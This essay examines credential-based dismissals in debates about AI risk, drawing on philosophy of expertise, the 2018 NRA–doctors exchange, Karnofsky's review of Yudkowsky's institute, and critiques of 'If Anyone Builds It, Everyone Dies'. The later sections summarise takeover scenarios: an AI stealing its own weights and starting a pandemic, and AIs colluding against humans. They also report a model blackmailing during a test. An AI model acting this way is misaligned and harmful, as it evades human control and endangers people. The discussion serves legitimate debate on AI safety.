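# "Stay in your lane": charges of missing credentials in disputes about AI risk

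## What a "stay in your lane" charge claims and how to test it

The dispute about AI risk is over whether artificial intelligence could do serious harm, how soon, and what to do about it. Participants include computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, linguists, clergy, legislators and writers without a degree. Critics have told people in all of these groups that they lack the training, job or publications to hold an opinion worth hearing. This is a credential charge, the claim that others should discount or ignore a person's statement about AI because the person lacks the right credentials. It becomes gatekeeping when the critic uses it to keep someone out of a discussion without answering their argument.

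Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. Most of that worry concerns superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task. AI safety is research on preventing advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including by escaping human control. AI ethics is research on the harms of AI systems to people and society, such as bias, surveillance and exploitation. "AI risk" can cover all of these harms. In *AI Risk Skepticism*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2021) uses it for privacy, discrimination and automated crime as well as for a superintelligence that endangers humanity.

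"Stay in your lane" became a slogan in American politics in 2018, during a dispute about guns. On 30 October, the American College of Physicians, a professional body of doctors, published a position paper on reducing deaths and injuries from firearms. On 7 November, the National Rifle Association (NRA), the gun-rights lobby, answered on Twitter: "Someone should tell self-important anti-gun doctors to stay in their lane." In the rest of the message, which KERA News (2018) printed in *After NRA Mocks Doctors, Physicians Reply*, the NRA complained that half the articles in *Annals of Internal Medicine* were pushing for gun control and that the medical community had consulted "NO ONE but themselves". Doctors replied in an open letter dated the same day, AFFIRM Research's *#ThisIsOurLane*, which drew more than 40,000 signatures.

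Many doctors replied. *Turning value into action*, a study of health workers' social media campaigning, counted over 20,000 comments under the NRA's message, against 3,100 likes. "We are not anti-gun: we are anti-bullet holes in our patients," wrote Esther Choo, a professor of emergency medicine. Judy Melinek, whose reply appears in DW's *'This is our lane'* (2018), asked whether the NRA had any idea how many bullets she pulled out of corpses each week, and said this was not only her lane but her highway. *Let's Join the Lane* (Zheng and Mushatt, 2019) argued that infectious-disease physicians also had a place in the debate, because they treat the infected wounds and bone infections of people who survive a shooting.

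These replies were effective, but a doctor who answers "this is our lane" accepts that people should speak only about their own field. The dispute is then about whose field it is. Knowing how many bullets a pathologist has removed does little to help a reader judge whether the College's recommendations would reduce deaths.

### Three claims in one phrase

A critic who tells someone to "stay in your lane" may mean that they should not speak on the subject, that their word is weak evidence, or that their argument contains an error that training would have prevented. Each of these claims needs its own support.

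"You may not speak" is a claim about permission, so facts about guns or computers have no bearing on it. It sometimes has the force of law. *The Role of Plastic Surgeons in Addressing Firearm Morbidity and Mortality* describes a former Florida law that prohibited physicians from discussing gun ownership with patients. Physicians who broke it faced fines of nearly $10,000 and the possible loss of their medical licences. Most people who tell others to stay in their lane have no such power, but they can press editors, conference organisers and officials to stop listening to them.

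The charge "your word is weak evidence" is about a person's reliability, and it may well be true. It matters only if people were being asked to rely on that person's word.

The most useful of these claims is that the argument contains an error that training would have prevented. It is also the most demanding, because the critic has to show where the error is. Once the critic has done so, the missing training explains the error but doesn't make the argument any weaker, since a professor who made the same error would be just as wrong.

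Critics move between these claims without saying so. For example, a critic may correctly point out that a novelist has never trained a neural network, then treat this as proof that the novelist's argument fails or that a newspaper should not have printed it.

### Testimony and argument

Whether a person's credentials matter depends first on whether the person is offering testimony or an argument. Testimony is a claim that the hearer is asked to accept on the speaker's word, while an argument gives premises and reasoning that the hearer can check without trusting the speaker. Most contributions mix the two, which is one reason disputes about credentials repeat without being settled.

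In *Experts* (2001), the standard treatment of the testimony side, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks the reader to imagine sitting in a parked car with closed eyes while somebody nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. The listener has some reason to believe the descriptions, but loses it on opening their eyes and seeing that the speaker is blindfolded, even though the descriptions haven't changed. Facts about a speaker can therefore greatly change what a listener ought to believe, and anyone who holds that credentials never matter has to account for this case.

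Goldman's main problem is harder. Two experts disagree, and a novice, who will not have time to become an expert, has to decide which of them to believe. He lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

- the arguments that the two experts give for their own views and against each other's;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by people who can judge expertise, which is where he puts degrees and other formal credentials;
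- evidence of interests and biases;
- track records, that is, past predictions and results that people have checked against what happened.

Goldman is cautious about how much a novice can learn from experts' arguments. Much of what an expert says is what he calls esoteric, meaning that the novice cannot assess whether it is true. But the novice can still see whether each expert responds to the other's evidence. If one offers a rebuttal to every piece of it and the other offers none in return, the novice has some indirect reason to think the first knows more, even without being able to judge the rebuttals. Goldman warns that an expert can create this impression just by being quick and polished. By this measure, an expert who answers an outsider only with a credential charge has offered no rebuttal, and a bystander may count that against the expert.

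Goldman argues that a degree shows that established members of a field were satisfied with a trainee's grasp of the methods and propositions they regard as fundamental. It indicates agreement with the certifiers, and is about as reliable as their own knowledge. Goldman cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that the real expertise of mental-health professionals was very much in doubt, even though the profession valued credentials highly. The problem is greater for existential risk from AI. Yampolskiy, who takes the risk very seriously, conceded in 2021 that superintelligent systems did not exist and that nobody could test their safety empirically. Credentials in such a field can show that someone knows the literature, but they are much weaker evidence that the person is right about the risk.

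Counting heads has a similar limit, which Goldman states exactly. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H, and the novice learns that expert Y believes it too. Y's agreement adds evidence only if

P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is true) > P(Y believes H | X believes H, and H is false).

If one expert would follow another's opinion just as readily if the claim were false, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the first opinion. A hundred loyal students of one teacher therefore count as one opinion. This applies to any consensus among researchers, whether they are worried about AI risk or not.

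Interests are often easier for a novice to see. Goldman reports that Friedberg and colleagues (1999) compared published studies on new cancer drugs by type of sponsor. The researchers in both groups had credentials, but 38% of the studies with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those with drug-company sponsors.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence of expertise, because statements that only an expert can assess today may be checkable by anyone later. Only astronomers can work out that an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on a given day in the next century, but anyone there on that day can see whether it happens. If someone repeatedly gets such predictions right, a novice has reason to think they know the subject. The gravest AI forecasts can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be left to check a correct prediction of human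 extinction. Novices have to rely on the forecaster's record on smaller questions instead.

In *On a razor's edge*, Douglas Walton (2014), a philosopher of argument, treats an appeal to expert opinion as a reasonable but defeasible argument, meaning that it stands until something defeats it. It has three premises: the source is an expert in some subject, the claim lies within that subject, and the source asserts the claim. The listener can test the argument with six questions: How credible is the source as an expert? Is the source an expert in the field to which the claim belongs? What exactly did the source say? Is the source personally reliable? Do other experts agree? Does the assertion rest on evidence?

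The most useful part of Walton's scheme here is that the burden of proof differs from question to question. Anyone may ask what evidence supports an expert's claim, and whoever relies on the expert must then produce some or lose the point. But someone who doubts the expert's personal reliability, or suggests that other experts disagree, must support that with evidence. Merely raising the question does not weaken the appeal to the expert.

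Walton also borrows a distinction from the philosopher John Pollock that shows the most a credential charge can achieve. Someone sees an object that looks red and concludes that it is red, then learns that a red light is shining on it. This information removes the reason for thinking the object red, without showing that it is some other colour. Pollock called this an undercutter, and distinguished it from a rebutter, which gives a reason to think the conclusion false. A true credential charge against testimony is an undercutter. If a speaker turns out to know nothing about AI, the listener goes back to having no view on whether AI is safe or dangerous.

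Walton also warns that a clever arguer can exploit people's deference to experts by making anyone who questions an expert look presumptuous. This is a form of gatekeeping because it discourages challenges by making them seem rude.

For the argument side, the usual reference within the AI-risk debate is *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay of 14 December 2007 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. His reasoning runs through a chain of causes. If a claim is true, good arguments for it tend to exist; experts meet those arguments and come to believe the claim. An expert's belief is thus a sign of arguments that the listener has not yet seen. Once the listener has them in hand, the sign has done its work:

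P(claim is true | argument, authority) = P(claim is true | argument).

Statisticians call this screening off. It holds only if the listener can follow the argument and the speaker has laid out all of it, and Yudkowsky grants that these conditions are never fully met. An expert is more likely to know of contrary evidence that the argument leaves out. Judging the strength of a step may also require a feel for the subject that takes a career to acquire. He therefore still gives authority a small weight, which a strong argument can easily overcome.

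In *How to Disagree*, the programmer and essayist Paul Graham (2008) ranks replies on a scale that rises from name-calling through ad hominem, complaints about tone, bare contradiction and counterargument to refutation of the central point. An ad hominem reply addresses the person instead of the claim, and it is fallacious when the person's traits do not bear on whether the claim is true. Graham classes "you lack the authority to write about this" as ad hominem and calls it a particularly useless sort, because good ideas often come from outsiders. He argues that if lack of authority led the author into mistakes, the critic should point to the mistakes. He accepts that a refutation can be completely mistaken, but holds that a reply near the bottom of the scale never convinces, whether or not it is right.

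Graham is right about arguments but too quick to generalize beyond them. He has in mind an essay that shows its reasoning and a reader who can tell whether an alleged mistake is real. Goldman's novice is by definition unable to tell, and how much this matters is a question of degree that some arithmetic can help answer.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10% of outsiders' arguments on some technical question are sound, compared with 40% of insiders' arguments. Lay and skilled readers both accept 95% of the sound arguments they check. Lay readers also accept 60% of the unsound ones, because these read well and their flaws are hard to see. Skilled readers accept only 5% of the unsound ones.

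Suppose outsiders make 1,000 arguments, of which 100 are sound. The lay reader accepts 95 of the sound arguments and 540 of the unsound ones, so 15% of the 635 accepted arguments are sound. From 1,000 arguments by insiders, the same reader accepts 380 sound and 360 unsound ones, so 51% of those accepted are sound. The skilled reader accepts 95 sound and 45 unsound arguments from outsiders, so 68% of those accepted are sound. From insiders, the skilled reader accepts 380 sound and 30 unsound arguments, which raises the share to 93%.

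| Reader | Unsound arguments let through | Chance that a passing argument is sound: outsider | Chance that a passing argument is sound: insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay | 60% | 15% | 51% |
| Skilled | 5% | 68% | 93% |
| Perfect | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When an argument convinces a lay reader, whether it is more likely sound than not depends on the author's credentials. The reader's own check raises the probability that an outsider's argument is sound only from 10% to 15%. When an argument convinces a skilled reader, that probability is well above half for insiders and outsiders alike. An outsider's argument that convinces a skilled reader is more likely to be sound, at 68%, than an insider's argument that convinces only a lay reader.

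Before any check, an insider's argument has odds of 2 to 3 of being sound and an outsider's has odds of 1 to 9, so the credential multiplies the odds by six, however skilled the reader is. The check multiplies the odds by 95/60, or about 1.6, when a lay reader does it, and by 95/5, or 19, when a skilled reader does. Credentials therefore matter most to readers who cannot check, but they still matter to any reader whose check is imperfect, which roughly matches Yudkowsky's qualification.

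Nobody knows the real percentages for AI risk, and the results depend on them. If 20% of outsiders' arguments were sound, the outsider's figures would rise from 15% to 28% for the lay reader and from 68% to 83% for the skilled one. An unsound argument can also have a true conclusion, so even a well-founded judgment that an argument is unsound doesn't show that its conclusion is false.

### Credentials as a filter

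The best case for credential charges is that they save time. An editor, an official or a busy researcher cannot read everything, and a public controversy attracts many cranks. On the invented numbers above, 40 percent of insiders' arguments are sound, compared with 10 percent of outsiders'. It would be odd to call a reader with only an hour to spare prejudiced for starting with the insiders' arguments.

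The case is even stronger for lay readers. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe when experts conflict. One can try to settle the issue oneself or judge how reliable the experts are. Goldman and his successors chose to judge the experts because settling the issue looks unpromising when the experts' training gives them a large advantage over the novice on that very question. A novice who tries anyway after a few evenings of reading is in the position of the lay reader in the table, who finds more than half of the bad arguments convincing.

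Filtering by credentials helps a reader decide what to read first, but it has no use once the reading is over. A critic who has plainly read an essay and then objects to its author's degree has already spent the time that the filter would have saved.

The filter also discards sound arguments, and how many depends on how much outsiders write. If outsiders and insiders each offer 1,000 arguments, a reader who ignores outsiders loses 100 of the 500 sound ones. If outsiders offer 10,000 at the same rate, that reader loses 1,000 of 1,400. Graham's remark that good ideas often come from outsiders can therefore be true even if any given outsider's argument is probably unsound. People on each side of this question tend to quote only the point that supports them.

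Filtering people by credentials reproduces the faults of whoever issues the credentials. Goldman notes that a whole research community may exaggerate the strength of its evidence, especially to outsiders, to protect its funding, and that a novice will have a hard time detecting this. Walton cites the journalist David Freedman, who concluded in 2010 that about two-thirds of the findings in leading medical journals were wrong. That is a good reason to question experts, but it does not show that people without medical training would have done better, and a credential charge is always a claim about how the two groups compare.

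Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018), in *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, tested how readers respond to attacks of this kind. They gave 439 college students unfamiliar scientific claims, some followed by a sentence attacking the research or the researcher, and asked them to rate each claim on a six-point scale. Ratings fell by an average of 0.63 points when students were told that the study had a serious flaw, such as a missing control group, and by 0.59 when they were told that the scientist had a financial conflict of interest. Ratings fell by only 0.07, which is indistinguishable from zero, when students were told that the scientist's doctorate came from a university with very low standards. On this evidence, disparaging someone's degree has little effect on what readers think of the claim. But all the scientists had the title "Dr.", so the experiment doesn't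 show how readers respond when the target has no doctorate or has one in another subject, which is the usual situation in the dispute about AI.

### Four questions for any charge

These considerations come down to four questions that one can put to any credential charge, whichever side it comes from.

1. Is it true that the person lacks the relevant knowledge?
2. Does the person ask for trust, or offer an argument?
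3. Does the question belong to the field that the critic names?
4. Does the critic show an error, and apply the same rule to allies?

The charge is fair when the person lacks the knowledge, is asking for trust, and is speaking about something the named field covers, and when the critic would say the same to a friend. If the person has offered an argument, a true charge is a reason to read the argument more carefully, but the critic can reject it only by finding something wrong with it.

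The first question is whether the person has the relevant knowledge, and a missing degree is only a clue. Goldman distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one, and people can have either without the other. The NRA's charge against doctors shows how such a charge can be partly true. Emergency doctors know what bullets do to bodies and what it takes to keep victims alive, but they don't learn in ordinary medical training which gun law would reduce shootings, although some doctors have studied it.

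The doctors' side both gave arguments and asked for trust. The College's paper, as CTV News' *Why doctors are taking on the NRA with #ThisIsOurLane campaign* describes it, set out a public health approach with a list of recommendations, which a reader could examine regardless of who wrote it. Choo and Melinek spoke from experience, so a charge against their competence would at least have been relevant, though it would have failed. Critics often confuse giving an argument with appealing to one's own authority. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation*, a review of experiments on fallacies, describes personal attacks that pass for legitimate challenges to a speaker's authority although the speaker never appealed to any.

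Deciding which field a question belongs to is harder than the word "lane" suggests. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) calls it epistemic trespassing when experts in one field pass judgement in another where they lack competence. Identifying it requires knowing where one field ends and another begins, and people can get this wrong. Yampolskiy's example is that an expert on cement is not necessarily an expert on where to put the emergency exits, even though both have a lot to do with buildings. A forecast that AI will cause human extinction crosses several such boundaries. How a system learns is a question for machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds systems which learn from data. Whether a company would switch off a profitable system that was misbehaving is a question of economics and politics, and how much weight to give a small chance of extinction is an old question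 in moral philosophy. A critic who says "this is a technical question" may be right about one premise and wrong about the next, so one has to ask which field each claim belongs to.

The NRA's message did somewhat more to show an error than its slogan did, because it linked to an article that disputed the College's claims. Readers who didn't follow the link saw only the insult. More people fail the second half of the question. A rule that only trained researchers may discuss gun deaths, for example, would also have excluded much of the gun lobby. *Establishing a taxonomy of potential hazards associated with communicating medical science* lists "questioning qualification" among the tactics that opponents use to discredit people who explain health research in public, and notes that the scepticism is typically one-sided.

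In the AI dispute, Yampolskiy complains that people without formal training in AI safety enjoy commenting on it, "on either side", and he thinks listeners should discount their opinions heavily. His examples, a professional atheist, a web developer and a psychologist, are all sceptics. He extends the charge to most AI researchers, whom he calls the "wrong experts", because building AI is a different skill from making it safe. Later in the same paper he classes the complaint that AI safety researchers are not coders as a biased objection. He can defend holding both positions by saying that the relevant training is in AI safety, not in coding. But a degree or a job in AI safety generally goes to people who already think the danger is real enough to work on. If credentials record agreement with the certifiers, as Goldman says, then someone who doubts the field's starting premise is unlikely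 ever to hold the credential that would entitle them to say so.

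## Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer, 2012 to 2025

Eliezer Yudkowsky, born in 1979, dropped out of middle school because of chronic health problems and never attended high school or college. In 2000 he founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He first wanted to build a superintelligence, but soon came to see one as a danger and turned the Institute towards preventing a catastrophe. He made his case mostly on two group blogs, Overcoming Bias and LessWrong, the second of which he founded in 2009. Readers call his collected posts the Sequences. In *More Was Possible*, a largely hostile review of his latest book, Collier calls him "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety and thinks most people in the field probably chose it because of him in some way.

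A critic who says that Yudkowsky has no formal training in AI is right. How much that matters depends on what the critic wants to settle, because a donor deciding whether to fund his research needs different information from a reader deciding whether his argument is sound.

### The 2012 review for GiveWell

In 2007 Holden Karnofsky co-founded GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors, and met supporters of the Singularity Institute. In 2010 he wrote on GiveWell's blog that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He still did not think the Institute was a strong opportunity for donors. In May 2012 he explained why at length in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, which he addressed to the Institute's supporters on LessWrong, Yudkowsky's own site. It became the site's most-upvoted article ever, according to Alignment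 Forum's *Holden Karnofsky*.

Many of his complaints were about things an outsider could check. Karnofsky thought that if the Institute had argued its enormous claims well, it should have won more impressive endorsements. Supporters had pointed him to the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but after watching both men speak he suspected they disagreed with the Institute. He wanted its staff to test themselves by attempting something outsiders would recognise as an achievement, such as a commercially viable invention, and he thought they had passed up chances to do so. They seemed to publish little for a staff of their size and to spend much of their time on blog posts and "rationality training". Thieves had also taken $118,803 from the Institute in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

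Karnofsky also objected that the Institute's staff seemed to believe they were more rational than the rest of the population, when he had seen no compelling evidence of it. Supporters referred him to the Sequences. He had read most of them, enjoyed them and disagreed with little, but he compared them to a series of sensible essays on what makes a good basketball player, which would not show that the author could play. He worried that the staff's belief did practical harm, because when other people rejected the Institute's arguments, the staff often seemed to conclude that those people reasoned badly instead of improving the arguments.

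Karnofsky wrote that he saw "no qualifications or achievements" that suited the staff to their task, but he asked for a record of achievement and would have accepted one from anybody. A successful business, a prestigious award, a clear innovation, or wealth and power would have impressed him, and none of these requires much schooling.

A donor has good reason to ask for it. The money pays for research nobody has done yet, so the donor has to rely on testimony from the people who will do it. If a charity repeats a programme that has worked before, donors can look at the results. The Institute proposed something new, so Karnofsky put heavy weight on its general competence. He judged the cause separately from the organisation. He thought reducing the risk of human extinction was a promising use of donors' money, and suggested that anyone committed to the cause set money aside for later grants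 to groups working on it.

Karnofsky pointed to the missing record, but he also devoted a large part of his review to the argument itself. The Institute hoped to develop a theory for building a "Friendly" AI, one whose goals would fit well enough with what humans want. Karnofsky replied that switching on an all-powerful system without experiments was more than 90% likely to go catastrophically wrong, even if a hundred of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked the design. He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to how AI developed.

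Karnofsky's most discussed objection was about what he called tool AI. In his account, an AI system first calculates which action would maximise some quantity, given its data. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool only shows the calculation to its user. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. Google Maps has no goal that would give it a reason to deceive the driver. Karnofsky believed that almost all existing software could run this way, that a very intelligent tool would be much safer than a very intelligent agent, and that such a tool could help researchers work out how to build a safe agent. He argued that the Institute might be adding to the danger by encouraging people to build agents.

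Karnofsky had himself been accused of lacking credentials. For years he had stayed out of the technical debate because he thought other people were better qualified, and some supporters of the Institute, whose founder had no degree, had dismissed his objections as "layman's misunderstandings". By 2012 he had talked to many of these supporters, and to outsiders who knew the subject, and had decided that nobody had published a clear answer to his objections.

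### The reply, and Karnofsky's change of mind

Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the review and said its complaints were either correct or ones the Institute had not addressed in clear writing. In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he conceded that the Institute's endorsements were weak and that, to his knowledge, it had not tried very hard to get better ones. He wrote that its staff, himself included, had often overestimated their rationality, and that its leaders had been "pretty irrational" about running an organisation. He also reported court judgments against two former employees over the theft, and better financial controls.

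Muehlhauser did not concede everything. He argued that rationality predicts success only weakly, so a lack of wealth and prizes is weak evidence of poor reasoning. On tool AI, he relied on Yudkowsky's earlier answer that someone has to examine a system's mathematics and foresee what it will do in the world, whether it is a tool or an agent, and that tools have hidden dangers of their own. Muehlhauser added that people have strong incentives to build agents, so even if six teams were careful enough to build only tools, a seventh could still build an agent. A LessWrong reader who worked as a systems administrator described the same incentive in ordinary work. Administrators write a program that answers a question and, once it answers reliably, let it act without asking.

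Muehlhauser also explained why the Institute had never addressed tool AI in print. He said that Kurzweil thought the obvious solution was to merge humans with machines, that other researchers thought different solutions were obvious, and that the leading AI textbook discussed the risk for three and a half pages without mentioning tools as an obvious answer. That is a reasonable excuse for not anticipating one particular objection, but it also shows how many objections the Institute had left unanswered.

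Four years later Karnofsky had changed his mind about much of this. By then he was running the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation that grew out of GiveWell. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that he had misread the lack of expert support, and he gave details in a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*. In 2012 he had assumed that experts had strong counterarguments to the Institute's claims but weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people who worked in machine learning, he came to think that most of them were uninterested in the question or afraid of looking unserious, and had no concrete reasons to dismiss it.

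The mistake can be put in the same form as Goldman's condition on expert agreement. If H is the claim that the risk is real, the experts' silence counts against H only if

P(experts stay silent | H is false) > P(experts stay silent | H is true).

Experts who have not looked at the question will stay silent in either case, so the two probabilities are about equal and their silence is evidence only that they have not looked.

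The reception of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) also influenced Karnofsky. It was much better than he had predicted for arguments so close to the Institute's, and he saw no AI researcher use his distinction between tools and agents against the book. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and now thought that it might make agents easier to build than tools, though he still saw some potential in tools. He concluded that no academic field could count as "the locus of relevant expertise" on the risk, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about it than Bostrom or the relevant staff at MIRI.

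Karnofsky's change of mind was a real concession to people he had once marked down for lacking credentials, but it doesn't show that Yudkowsky's argument is correct. He was persuaded partly because respected people had begun to agree, notably the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and this was the kind of evidence he had found missing in 2012. He also said he was not certain he had been right to change his mind. According to the podcast Clearer Thinking, he later worked for the AI company Anthropic on its policy for handling the risks of advanced systems, which matters to anyone inclined to take his later view on trust.

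His demand for a track record held up better than his inference from silence. MIRI improved its operations after 2012 and addressed some of his criticisms. His opinion of it rose as a result, which is how a donor should respond.

### Yann LeCun and the case for peer review

In a 2023 article in *Time*, Yudkowsky called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large AI training runs and said governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. That April he argued on Twitter with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then chief AI scientist at Meta.

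In the part of the exchange about AI, LeCun said that discussing the safety of superhuman systems before anyone had a credible design was like debating "the sex of angels". He thought the worst outcome was that engineers would fail to make such systems safe and then not deploy them. He also suggested that society could use laws to control AI, much as it does with corporations. Yudkowsky answered that groups of people do not add up to a superhuman mind. He doubted that all of Meta's employees together surpassed the mathematician John von Neumann in every kind of brilliance, so he thought experience with corporations would be of little help in controlling something smarter than everyone.

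The rest of the exchange was more personal and had no bearing on whether a superintelligence would be dangerous. LeCun accused Yudkowsky of scaremongering and frightening teenagers. Yudkowsky replied that LeCun had a senior job at Facebook and had contributed to many cases of teenage depression.

Readers discussing the exchange also quoted LeCun as saying that scientists must learn methods to avoid deluding themselves, and that they learn these by doing a PhD, "getting your research past your advisor" and publishing work that survives peer review. The readers disagreed about whether he meant that this was the only way to learn, and one was unsure of the context. The remark was a credential charge if he aimed it at Yudkowsky, and it also contains the best defence of making such a charge against him.

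Yudkowsky asks governments to halt an industry, by force if necessary. Collier writes that Yudkowsky worked out the main ideas behind this demand largely on mailing lists and blogs, mostly between 2005 and 2008. He did publish some chapters in academic collections and some conference and workshop papers, but much of his case has never gone to an independent referee whose objections he had to answer before publication. A drug company could not get a new pill approved on the strength of its founder's blog, and the stakes here are far higher. Blog readers are no substitute for referees, because those who stay on a site tend to already like its founder's way of thinking. Karnofsky found in 2012 that important objections had no clear published answer, and Muehlhauser largely agreed.

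This is a fair criticism of the work, but it doesn't depend on the author's credentials. An author without a degree can submit a paper, and a professor's blog posts are no better reviewed than anyone else's. LeCun also posted his view that a sudden jump to superhuman AI was "utterly impossible" online without peer review. Referees would also have had limited power to settle the matter. They can catch muddled definitions and missing literature, but if Karnofsky was right in 2016 that no field had the relevant expertise, it is hard to say who should have refereed a forecast of human extinction. The lack of review is a good reason for readers to trust Yudkowsky's conclusions less until someone has examined the arguments, but it isn't a reason to avoid examining them.

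### The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky next set out the whole case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that he wrote with Nate Soares, MIRI's president. Little, Brown published it in September 2025. The clearest short account of its reasoning is by a critic, Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, an essay for the law and security site Lawfare. The argument has roughly five steps.

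1. Someone will eventually build a superintelligence. Companies are trying to and stand to profit, AI systems can speed up the research, and nothing in physics forbids it.
2. Engineers "grow" modern AI systems and cannot design them line by line. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers how it will behave. Training for success also produces systems that act as if they want things, in the way a chess program acts as if it wants to win.
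3. The goals that emerge will not be the ones the engineers intended. Evolution favoured organisms that survive and reproduce, and the result was humans who crave ice cream.
4. A superintelligence with alien goals would have little use for humans and would defeat them. It could think thousands of times faster than they do, copy itself in minutes and invent weapons that nobody foresees.
5. Engineers get only one try. They can test their safety methods only on systems too weak to kill everyone, and the methods must then work the first time on a system that is strong enough.

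Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that governments should use an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence. They would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring.

### Where the critics disagree with it

The computer scientist and writer Cal Newport disputes the first step. In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, he responds to an interview Yudkowsky gave about the book and complains that Yudkowsky never explained in it how anyone would build a superintelligence. He compares this to lecturing a bioethics conference on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus before anyone can clone one. The book does offer reasons to expect superintelligence someday, though Yudkowsky and Soares give no date. Newport also rejects the idea that AI systems will build better AI systems, because the best coding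 models he knew of struggled with anything beyond basic demonstrations. That claim was about the models of autumn 2025 and needs checking again with each new generation.

A safety researcher who is sceptical of today's language models replied in the comments. He wrote that people should certainly be giving talks about fences if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus and some of the field's founders were warning that success could wipe out humanity. The analogy supports Newport's argument only if superintelligence is as remote as he thinks, which is the point in dispute.

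Most of the other objections concern the AI's goals and the claim that engineers get only one try. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, argue that the comparison with evolution fails. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns in its lifetime. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think this is closer to how a brain learns and that upbringing is a better comparison. A child raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably grow up to condemn it. Kraus adds that evolution had no engineer who could pause it, run tests and make changes.

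Barnett and his co-authors also say that Yudkowsky and Soares have almost no evidence. An online supplement to the book lists cases of AI systems misbehaving, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test and a chatbot that praised Hitler. They reply that such behaviour is all too human and so counts against the theory of alien goals. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares treat friendly behaviour by current systems as uninformative, and write that by the same reasoning a colleague who brings cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

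The point about evidence is strong, because a theory that fits both friendly and hostile behaviour predicts neither. Readers of the essay raised two serious replies. One was that a superintelligence with ordinary human selfishness could be dangerous enough without alien goals. The other was that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are capable of it. The second reply is plausible but makes the theory harder to test, which was Barnett and his colleagues' complaint. Their observation that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone dates from November 2025, and later evidence could contradict it.

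Collier, who worries about superintelligence herself, finds a different fault in the same part of the argument. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize that engineers grow AI systems. But Yudkowsky had reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected engineers to write AI by hand. She argues that the way engineers build current systems therefore cannot be the reason for the danger.

Only Kraus spends much time on whether a hostile superintelligence would win. In the book's fictional scenario, an AI called Sable steals a copy of itself from its developer, gets into biological laboratories and starts a pandemic. Kraus points out that better security at AI companies and laboratories would make each of these steps harder, and that cheap AI models could monitor the more powerful ones. Kraus adds that by the time a superintelligence existed, there might also be billions of other capable AI agents,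 some on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that such agents would collude with each other and leave humans out. Kraus answers that it might be easier than they think to align these agents, meaning to get their goals to match what people want, and that alignment wouldn't have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

Collier, Kraus and Barnett's group all object to the idea of a single try. Collier says the idea depends on a fast takeoff, a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it, which the book mentions in two sentences of its introduction and does not defend. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments do not depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees. Barnett and his co-authors observe that there are many degrees of power between helplessness and world domination. Microsoft, for instance, would be hard to shut down but could not easily take over the world. They say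 AI systems will pass through these intermediate degrees, and engineers can learn from what goes wrong there.

This seems to be the weakest step as the book presents it. Gradual progress would still leave part of the problem, because there would eventually be a first system that could win if it tried. But engineers would come to that system with experience of others only slightly weaker. How much of that experience would carry over depends on how AI systems change as they improve, and Yudkowsky and Soares give little reason to be certain that none of it would.

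None of these objections depends on Yudkowsky's schooling. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have an obvious interest in his being wrong, since they founded an AI company, Mechanize, and say their critics accuse them of working to destroy the world. Their arguments still need answers. They call his method "more theology than science", but they explain what they mean, and they warn that outsiders can too easily dismiss him and Soares as religious leaders.

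### Dismissing the author, and dismissing the idea by its origin

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, a review for the *New Statesman*, Watkins (2025) attacks Yudkowsky himself. He writes that Yudkowsky is not "a serious person" and that treating him as one harms everybody. He discusses Yudkowsky's abandoned schooling, his Harry Potter fan fiction, his unpleasant admirers and the death of his brother at nineteen, and concludes that the book is really about Yudkowsky's fear of death. Near the end Watkins admits, "I can't tell you if AI will one day kill us all."

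That is a strange admission in a review of a book about whether AI will kill us all. Watkins briefly summarises the argument without saying which step fails. He comes closest to an objection when he doubts that intelligence exists as a single property, but he doesn't develop the point. He is also careless with Yudkowsky's record when he refers to past talk of "nuclear strikes on data centres". Yudkowsky's proposal in *Time* was alarming, but it was for airstrikes, even at the risk of a nuclear war.

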